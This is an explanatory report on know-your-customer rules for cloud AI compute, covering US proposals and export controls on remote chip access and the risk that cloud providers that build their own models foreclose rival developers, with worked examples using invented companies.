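# Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute and the risk of foreclosing rival AI developers

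## Cloud compute, customer checks and foreclosure explained

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud compute requires a company that rents out computing power to establish who its customers are, who owns them and, in some versions, what they intend to use it for. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes mostly from specialized AI chips, which customers rent by the hour or under contracts that run for years. Banks have followed similar rules for decades. The case for extending them to the cloud starts with the fact that a company that cannot legally buy a chip can still use one remotely in a data center where someone else owns it. The United States has restricted some of that remote use by Chinese companies since November 19, 2026.

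Several of the companies that would carry out the checks also build AI models or own part of a company that does, so some of their customers are their competitors. A security rule could give such a company extra information about a competitor and a lawful reason to refuse it service. Competition lawyers worry about how the company would use both.

### Why developers rent, and from whom

Few AI developers could own all the chips they use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and concluded that most developers cannot practically build and maintain their own data centers. A large data center can also take years to build, and demand for AI compute still exceeded supply in the summer of 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Beyond rockets and satellites,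 SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (2026). A developer whose product suddenly takes off therefore has to rent from whoever has chips to spare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in this position in the first quarter of 2026, when its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) described a "severe compute deficit" as one of the company's most pressing problems. By October Anthropic had $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

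The basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which provides remote servers, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. For AI training, networking matters nearly as much as the chips, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually while they work on one model. Larger providers have an advantage. Microsoft explains in its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), that large data centers cost less per unit of computing than small ones, and that pooling many customers' demand keeps the machines busier.

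Three kinds of company sell this product, and a customer check means something different at each.

An integrated provider rents out compute and also develops AI models or holds a large stake in a developer. Among American companies, four clearly fit the description as of December 2026:

- Google builds the Gemini models and held 13.4% of Anthropic when that company listed its shares in November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).
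- Amazon builds the Nova models and held 14.6% of Anthropic at the same date, with notes that would lift its share to 23.6% if it converted them in full.
- Microsoft introduced MAI-1 preview, the first foundation model it trained entirely in-house, in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). It also held about 27% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).
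- SpaceX builds the Grok models through xAI, which it acquired in February 2026, and rents chips to both Anthropic and Google.

Meta may become a fifth. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* that Meta was building a cloud business in July 2026 and holding early talks about leasing compute to Anthropic.

These stakes can earn Amazon and Google money but give them little power over Anthropic. Their shares are in a non-voting class, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but it profits when Anthropic does well. That gives it some reason to treat Anthropic gently as a customer, a reason it doesn't have with developers in which it owns no shares. Anthropic itself finds the arrangement awkward, and its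 prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

A neocloud is a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips and usually has no leading model of its own. CoreWeave is the best-known American example. A neocloud can learn a great deal about its customers but can use little of it against them, because it sells nothing that competes with their models. SpaceX is harder to classify. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* applies the word "neocloud" to its rental business, and Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, relays a New York Times report that rentals have made the AI division SpaceX's main source of revenue. But as long as SpaceX trains Grok, it has the same reasons as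 an integrated provider to care how its customers fare.

A reseller buys capacity from a cloud company and resells it to its own customers. This makes identification harder, because the company that owns the chips may know only the reseller, whose customer may be the actual user or another reseller. Egan and Heim's proposed checks would have providers look into these downstream customers where relevant. How far down the chain a provider must look partly determines what a KYC rule catches.

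### Customer checks, from banks to clouds

In the United States, the banking model is based on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress expanded through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. When a customer opens an account, the bank collects identifying details and verifies them under a written procedure called a customer identification program. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces these duties, has defined a beneficial owner as any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The bank then rates each customer's risk and examines riskier customers more closely.

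The duty continues after the account is open. The bank watches for activity that does not fit what it knows about the customer, and reports it to the government. Suppose a bakery with one shop starts to deposit $9,500 in cash every morning. No single deposit breaks a rule, but the pattern is odd for a bakery, and each deposit is just below the $10,000-a-day threshold for reporting cash to the US government. Splitting payments to stay under that threshold is called "structuring", and Congress eventually made it a crime.

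According to Egan and Heim, regulators left the reporting duties unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, as did evasion by customers. Egan and Heim also cite an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

Much of the model transfers easily to cloud compute. A developer that wants to rent thousands of chips is a company with directors, owners and a tax number, and it has already given most of those details to its bank. A cloud provider can check them against the same government lists of restricted parties. Ownership also matters because US export controls can depend on where a customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the part of the US Commerce Department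 that runs export controls, wrote that test into its licensing policy for advanced chips. So a provider may have to identify both the people who control a customer and the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

A cloud provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip exporter cannot recall a chip after it has shipped.

Monitoring transfers less well from banks to cloud providers. A bank can see the sender, recipient and amount of each payment it is supposed to monitor, whereas a cloud provider sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The provider also knows which chips they are and how they are networked, because the customer specified this in the order. Egan and Heim think these details give useful hints about whether the customer is training a model or running one, but both uses can be very demanding, so the hints may mislead. Some providers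 also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Providers can easily ask customers what they are using the chips for, but the answers are hard to verify.

Cloud providers also lack the system for cooperation that banking has. The Financial Action Task Force sets banking standards across borders, and 166 national financial intelligence units share their findings through the Egmont Group. A developer could split a project among several cloud providers to avoid notice, much as people split bank transactions to avoid reporting requirements, a practice called structuring. The obvious remedy is for providers to share information, but Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict this because the providers compete with one another.

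The difference from banking that matters most for competition is that an integrated provider competes with some of the customers it checks. If it learns what a rival developer plans to do with 50,000 chips, and when, it learns something about that rival's next model, whereas a bank gains no advantage in the bread business by learning who owns a bakery. The provider knows the size and date of the order even without a KYC rule. A rule can add the stated purpose and the ownership details. Probably more important, it can add a duty to refuse some customers, which leaves the provider to judge which ones.

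### Measuring compute: FLOP and TPP

A KYC rule for compute usually needs a threshold so that providers don't have to investigate every student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Rules mostly set this threshold using two measures, one of the job being run and one of the chip.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. A chip's speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the similar names cause a good deal of confusion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so in an hour at full speed it completes

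990 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Real training runs waste much of that capacity while chips wait for data. At 40% of full speed, a plausible rough figure, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train needs about 70 million chip-hours, or about 100,000 H100s for a month.

Egan and Heim favor a FLOP threshold because providers bill by the chip-hour and can calculate a customer's FLOP from their own invoices, without reading any customer's data. That seems right, but the invoices give only an upper limit. They do not show how much of the chips' speed the customer used, or whether the hours went into one large model, ten small ones, or answering users' questions.

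Total processing performance (TPP) measures the performance of the chip itself. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H100, that is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it is handling shorter numbers. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its score is the same (1,980 × 8). When BIS rewrote its chip controls in October 2023, partly to simplify the calculations, it set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that.

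### What foreclosure means

Compute is an input to an AI model, as flour is to bread. Input foreclosure occurs when a supplier refuses or worsens supply to a competitor in order to weaken it. Foreclosure is total if supply stops, and partial if supply continues but becomes more expensive, slower or worse. Partial foreclosure is much harder to spot. A rival developer might get its chips three months late, get an older generation of them, or face a security review that never finishes, but each of these also happens for innocent reasons. An honest refusal on security grounds can leave a developer just as short of chips, but it is not foreclosure because the supplier isn't trying to weaken a competitor.

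Competition authorities ask whether a firm is able to foreclose rivals, whether it has an incentive to, and whether competition would suffer as a result. The European Commission set out these three questions in its 2008 guidelines on mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain.

A cloud provider's ability to foreclose a developer depends mostly on the developer's alternatives. Withholding chips does little damage if the developer can rent equivalent ones elsewhere within a week, but it can do a lot if other clouds have no spare capacity or if moving would take months.

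The incentive is a matter of arithmetic. By turning a rival away, the provider gives up the profit it made on the rental; call that R. In return, some fraction d of the rival's customers switch to the provider's own model. If all of them together would be worth a profit of G, then refusal pays when

d × G > R.

As a hypothetical example, if the rental earned $1 billion a year and the rival's customers were worth $6 billion, refusing to rent would lose the provider money if 10% of those customers switched but make money if 20% did. Two features of the current market change this calculation. During a shortage, the provider can rent the same chips to someone else almost immediately, which pushes the lost rental income (R) toward zero. And if the customers switch to a developer the provider only partly owns, the provider receives only its share of the gain, so a 14.6% stake gives it a far weaker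 motive to refuse than having its own model would.

A firm with the ability and the incentive to foreclose a rival may still not cause legally relevant harm. The last question is whether foreclosure harms competition as a whole, meaning the prices, quality and choice that users of AI models face. Harm to one developer is not enough to show this. Users may hardly notice if five strong developers remain, but they will if the foreclosed company was the only serious challenger.

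KYC rules for compute raise four disputes. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the checks work, given shell companies, resellers and how little a provider can see. They also disagree about whether the cost of compliance favors the largest clouds, one of which, Microsoft, publicly called for such rules in 2023. The third dispute, over foreclosure, is whether integrated providers would use the checks against rivals or would value the rental income more than the competitive advantage. Finally, people who take that danger seriously differ over which safeguards would help without weakening the checks.

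## US proposals for identity checks and reports on AI training

The most detailed US plan for customer checks in the cloud is a rule that BIS proposed on January 29, 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them was going to train a powerful AI model. The proposal apparently never became law, but it sets out what a provider would collect about a customer and how much the provider would decide for itself. The concern about foreclosure depends on both.

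### Two executive orders behind one proposal

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) starts by describing how foreign hackers rented American servers, used them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then abandoned them and rented others. Foreign resellers made the hackers harder for investigators to trace, because some might keep no record of who their customers were.

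President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, to deal with this problem. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities and allowed the department to restrict some foreign accounts. Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. Some commenters warned that skilled hackers would get past any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign cloud providers. Providers had no uniform practice at the time, but they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

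President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI issued on October 30, 2023, added two requirements. American providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. BIS combined the requirements of both orders in one proposal. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency.

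### Identity checks for foreign customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would apply to any "U.S. person" that offers IaaS. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The rule would cover free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines, as long as customers can run software they choose. A company that only sells access to a finished chatbot would probably not be covered.

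The identity checks have no compute threshold. A provider would have to check both a student in Nairobi who rents one small server and a developer that rents 50,000 chips, though it could adjust the depth of the check to the risk.

Most American developers, however, would face only the first check, in which the provider works out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. If they are, the rest of the rule doesn't apply. The test for a beneficial owner is the one banks use, so a Delaware company whose founder lives in Paris and owns 30% would stay within the rule. An integrated provider could therefore use these checks against a rival only if the rival was foreign or had a foreign beneficial owner.

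Before it opens an account for a foreign customer, the provider collects:

- the customer's legal name, address and country of organization, and the names of its beneficial owners
- the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, an email address and a phone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login

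The list does not include what the customer wants the servers for.

The provider would then verify these details, from documents or by other methods, until it can "form a reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Commerce would let each provider choose what evidence to accept and write its own customer identification program, suited to its size and risks. The program would also have to specify what happens when a check fails, including when the provider will refuse an account, allow restricted or monitored use in the meantime, or close the account, and what redress the customer has.

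Some commenters had asked for this flexibility, which makes sense for an industry that includes both Amazon and companies with a few dozen servers. But the proposal gives no deadline for finishing a check, so a provider could take two days to check one customer and two months to check another without obviously breaking the rule.

Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have to re-verify customer information periodically. Providers would also have to keep the records from outsiders and from employees "without a need-to-know". That should prevent the provider's own AI developers from seeing them, but the proposal doesn't define a need to know or address the possibility that the provider competes with the customer.

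### Resellers, exemptions and penalties

A foreign reseller would need a written identification program, and the American provider would be responsible for that program. If the provider had evidence that the reseller was neglecting the program, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. An American reseller counts as a provider itself, though it could adopt its supplier's program by agreement.

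Every provider would certify its program to Commerce once a year. The certification would describe how the provider verifies customers and how it detects hacking and large training runs. It would also give the number of unverified foreign accounts and the date the provider will cut each one off. A new provider would have to certify before accepting its first foreign customer. Commerce could demand the full program within ten calendar days, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit.

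A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by setting up an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which looks for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the heads of defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence. An applicant would have a better chance if it cooperated with police investigations and joined a consortium in which providers share data about abuse. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time, and it would not cover the report on AI training.

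Commerce could also impose "special measures" that prohibit or place conditions on accounts held by a particular foreign person or by people in a particular foreign jurisdiction. Each measure could last up to 365 days unless extended, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply.

A cloud provider could refer a case to the Secretary, so in principle an American company could ask the government to investigate a foreign competitor. I doubt that would work well against an honest competitor, because the Secretary would have to find reasonable grounds to conclude that there was malicious cyber activity, consult six other senior officials and issue a written determination.

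The maximum civil penalty under the proposal is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $500 million compute contract, the maximum would be $1 billion. A willful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The proposal has no penalty for turning away a customer who would have passed the check. Compliance officers therefore have good reason to refuse doubtful cases, even at a company that doesn't want to harm anyone.

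### The report on AI training

A provider would have to file a separate training report when it has "knowledge" of a deal, by or for a foreign person, that might lead to the training of a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity, such as hacking or disinformation. The proposal takes its definition of knowledge from the export regulations. That definition covers both being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider couldn't escape the duty by choosing not to ask.

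In one of several examples Commerce gave, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer, partly in credits for the American company's servers, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. The company must report the deal, even though it is helping the developer. In another, a model does not meet the technical conditions when training starts but does after adjustments during the run, and the duty to report begins then.

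The report repeats the customer's identity details and adds information about the run:

- the estimated number of computing operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip
- how the developer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs
- security incidents in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to the weights or source code

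The provider has 15 calendar days to file. A foreign reseller has the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Corrections and answers to follow-up questions are also due within 15 days.

A competitor would learn much more from this report than from the identity check. The estimated number of operations is a better guide to the size of the next model than the chip order is. The report also includes the security history, which a developer would be unlikely to volunteer to a competitor.

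The proposal's text does not contain the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that some accounts attribute to it. The definition starts from a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also includes models with other "technical parameters of concern". Commerce would specify the technical conditions later, in separate interpretive rules.

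The 10²⁶ figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which supplied a temporary test for use until Commerce wrote its own. A model met that test if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Counting 16-bit operations, the cluster would need

10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100 chips,

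or about half as many if one counts the chip's faster 8-bit operations. At full capacity it would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Commerce could have kept this test, moved the numbers or chosen conditions that had nothing to do with compute.

### An invented customer, from sign-up to report

Suppose the rule is in force and Commerce has adopted the order's temporary test. Tejo Modelos, an invented AI developer in Lisbon, wants to rent chips from Granite Cloud, an invented American provider that also sells its own language model. Tejo's founder owns 45% of the company, a Brazilian investor owns 30%, and employees own the rest. The chief executive runs the business but owns no shares.

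Tejo applies on March 3. Granite has to identify three beneficial owners: the founder and the investor, because each holds at least 25%, and the chief executive, because the job gives its holder control of the company. Tejo sends an extract from the Portuguese company register and three passports, all of which Granite's program accepts. The account opens a week later, and Tejo rents 20 servers for testing. Granite doesn't have to report anything to Commerce yet.

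On June 1, Tejo signs a contract for 110,000 H100s from September 1 and tells Granite that it will use them for one training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% of full speed, the run will take about 53 days. Both the run and the cluster exceed the reporting thresholds, so Granite must report to Commerce by June 16, eleven weeks before training begins. If Commerce asks on June 30 how Tejo will protect its weights, Granite has until July 15 to answer. If Tejo had rented the chips through a Lisbon reseller, the reseller would have had to report to Granite by June 16, and Granite would have had to report to Commerce by July 1.

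The report only notifies Commerce, so Tejo doesn't need the government's permission and can start on schedule. But Granite has had to gather the details of a competitor's next model, and whether those details reach its own AI team depends on how well it enforces the need-to-know limit.

Tejo could also have avoided the report by training more slowly on a smaller cluster. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be too small to meet the test, but the same run would take about 292 days. Few developers would accept that delay in a fast-moving market, though a government program under less time pressure might.

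### A report straight from the developer

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a different design in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Developers and the owners of large computing clusters would report to the government themselves. The proposal also had a different legal basis. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains that Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government survey and direct industry for national defense.

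According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), this proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and clusters with networking of at least 300 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Companies would notify BIS every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. Companies with nothing to report would in some cases have to confirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS wanted the information to help ensure that advanced AI was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries.

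The two proposals covered different developers. The September proposal applied to US persons, so an American company with Tejo's plans would have had to report under it but would not have been covered by January's training report. The September proposal did not cover Tejo, which is in Lisbon. There was a fair reason for the January proposal to rely on the cloud provider, which may be the only party to the deal that US law can easily compel.

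Reporting directly to the government is better for a developer worried about its provider, because the details of its next model don't pass through a competitor's compliance department. But a developer could leave a training run out of its own report, and the government would lose the check a cloud provider can make by comparing what a customer says with the chips that customer rents. Under the September proposal, the cluster owner's own report would have offered a partial check on such omissions, because the government would have known where the large clusters were.

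### The proposals after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

The revocation did not automatically withdraw either proposal. In February 2026, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an unofficial index of federal rules, listed no final rule for the January proposal. The index also listed none for the September proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security. A blank entry in an unofficial index is weak evidence, but members of Congress were still drafting bills in 2026 to create identity checks, which would make little sense if Commerce had already finalized them. Commerce also does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal of either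 proposal. Most likely both are still proposals that nobody is working on, and proposed rules are not legally binding.

Executive Order 13984 is probably still in force, because Trump issued it himself and the January 2025 revocation covered Biden's orders. It depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015, which lapses unless the president renews it each year. In June 2025 Trump amended Obama's order but left the emergency in place.

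The January proposal has therefore lost only part of its legal basis. Commerce could in principle still finalize the identity checks, the exemption and the special measures under Executive Order 13984. The training report and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from Executive Order 14110, so both would need a new order or some other legal authority. The temporary 10²⁶ test was also part of Executive Order 14110 and ended with it.

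### The Cloud Security Act

On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, announced a much more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The reports would be voluntary, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

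The sponsors say that existing law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider takes a legal risk if it reports a customer it suspects. They don't name the law, but the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) points to the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The bill refers to the sections of that law that list exceptions to its ban on disclosure. The bill's full title includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government", which suggests that it would add to those lists.

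The obstacle is real but perhaps smaller than the sponsors suggest. The 1986 act lets a provider disclose information with the customer's consent, and a provider could try to obtain that consent in its terms of service, though a court might not accept it. The act also does little for a developer worried about its own provider. It restricts what the provider may tell the government about a customer's account, but lets it give private parties most records other than the content itself.

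Descriptions of the bill conflict. Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) also reported mandatory know-your-customer rules. The conflict probably stems from an earlier Gottheimer draft from January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), which matches that description almost word for word.

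That much tougher draft would have required providers to verify their foreign customers and to notify the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency about any linked to a "specified foreign entity", a tax-law category that includes companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Commerce would have had 180 days to write the regulations and would have had to cut off any such customer it found using American servers for malicious cyber activity.

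Under the voluntary version, a provider would choose which suspicions to report. It could in theory use that discretion against competitors, but mainly those tied to adversary countries, and a report to Commerce would not by itself cut off anyone's access to chips. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on June 30, 2026.

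## Export controls on remote access to AI chips

Unlike the 2024 proposals, export law requires customer checks indirectly, and its checks are already in force. When BIS forbids companies to supply a product to certain users without a license, a seller must find out who its users are in order to comply. The export regulations have long included "know your customer" guidance for this purpose. It lists red flags that should prompt the seller to ask more questions, such as a buyer who is vague about what a product is for.

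For years these checks covered people who bought chips but not people who rented them, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent a thousand of them in Malaysia. A cloud customer receives the results of a computation while the hardware stays where it is. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was outside the export regulations and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

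### From the buyer of a chip to its user

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have brought cloud providers further into the export control system. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for close allies and for data center companies that BIS had approved. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This affected cloud providers because a foreign customer that trained such a model on American servers would probably want to take the weights home. BIS listed this situation as a red flag, which gave providers a reason to ask who owned the customer and what it was training.

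In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issued much narrower guidance. A company might need a license to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for customers based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few sellers would know this before a model was trained. The guidance also gave sellers more practical warning signs, including a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered.

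In January 2026 BIS made KYC an explicit condition of some chip sales to China. It agreed to consider licenses case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Buyers had to have procedures for checking their customers and preventing unauthorized remote use. This arrangement seems unreliable, because it depends on Chinese companies to enforce an American rule against their own customers.

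Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies abroad, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure that this requirement still applied. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The law firm advised exporters to trace each customer's ownership up to its ultimate beneficial owners.

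BIS allowed genuine data center operators that already had such chips and were otherwise following the regulations to keep using them until further notice. But it also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* described as a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

None of this settled what happened when a data center with no Chinese owner bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company.

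### The remote access rule

BIS released a rule on exactly that question on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. Unusually, BIS did not write it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. (The "super intelligence" in the title is ordinary AI. An executive order changed the government's term for it.)

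This is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still taking comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, and BIS could change the details afterwards.

The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to have a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", the government's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, calls the section a "logical extension" of the existing controls on sales to the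 same companies.

The rule still controls chips, not the rental service itself. It applies to the rental through the word "transfer", which in export law includes a change in who uses an item or what it is used for within a foreign country, even if the item stays in place.

Suppose Selat Compute, an invented data center company in Johor, Malaysia, lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2025. It rents 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer in Hangzhou. Those chips total about 9.5 million TPP, under the rule's limit of 12 million. In January the developer asks for 200 more, bringing the total to about 12.6 million. Selat now needs a license, although the customer is the same and the chips have been in the same building for over a year.

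Because the rule relies on transfers, it probably doesn't cover data centers in the United States. The regulations define a transfer as a change within a foreign country, and a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia has never left the United States. BIS also describes the rule's purpose in terms of foreign data centers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore appears to need no license under section 744.24, though other controls, such as those on support for weapons programs, could still apply. Wiley similarly but more cautiously concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

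A separate part of the rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This exemption could help American cloud providers compete in those countries. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

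### What a data center has to find out

The definition of knowledge is the same as in the January 2024 proposal, so a data center cannot protect itself by declining to ask questions. The test applies at the time of each transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server maker that sells to a data center that appears suitable shouldn't be liable if the data center unexpectedly takes on a large Chinese customer two years later. The data center then needs the license, even if it had no part in the original export.

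Export regulations normally exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Foreign companies often rely on this exemption, but under section 744.24 they cannot use it for a server that contains controlled American chips.

The rule also covers indirect access, which matters because the company that signs the contract may not be the one that uses the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report of one such case. Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba, in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. YTL could have missed Alibaba's involvement if it had checked only Speedmatrix.

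BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns part of a customer or controls it, even through other companies. This goes further than the license test. A developer headquartered in France with a 5% Chinese shareholder has no Chinese parent, so a data center can rent it any number of chips without a license under section 744.24. BIS still expects the data center to look for that shareholder, which a bank applying only its 25% ownership test would not have to do.

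It can also be hard to tell where a company has its headquarters. A developer might be registered in Singapore, while its chief executive splits her time between Singapore and Shenzhen and most of its engineers work in Shenzhen. A cautious data center owner might decide that the developer is headquartered in China and turn it away. An owner with a competing model could use the same reason as a pretext for refusing a rival.

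The data center's operator sometimes also has to find out what the customer is doing. The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as language models, and some companies, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, develop both. An operator that rented 5,000 chips to such a company would need to know how many were being used for each purpose, and would have to rely largely on what the customer said.

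### What 12 million TPP means in practice

The rule applies to access above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough, which is fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s together perform

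760 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI. The order's threshold for clusters would have covered only those with about 101,000 H100s or more, roughly 130 times the number of chips considered here.

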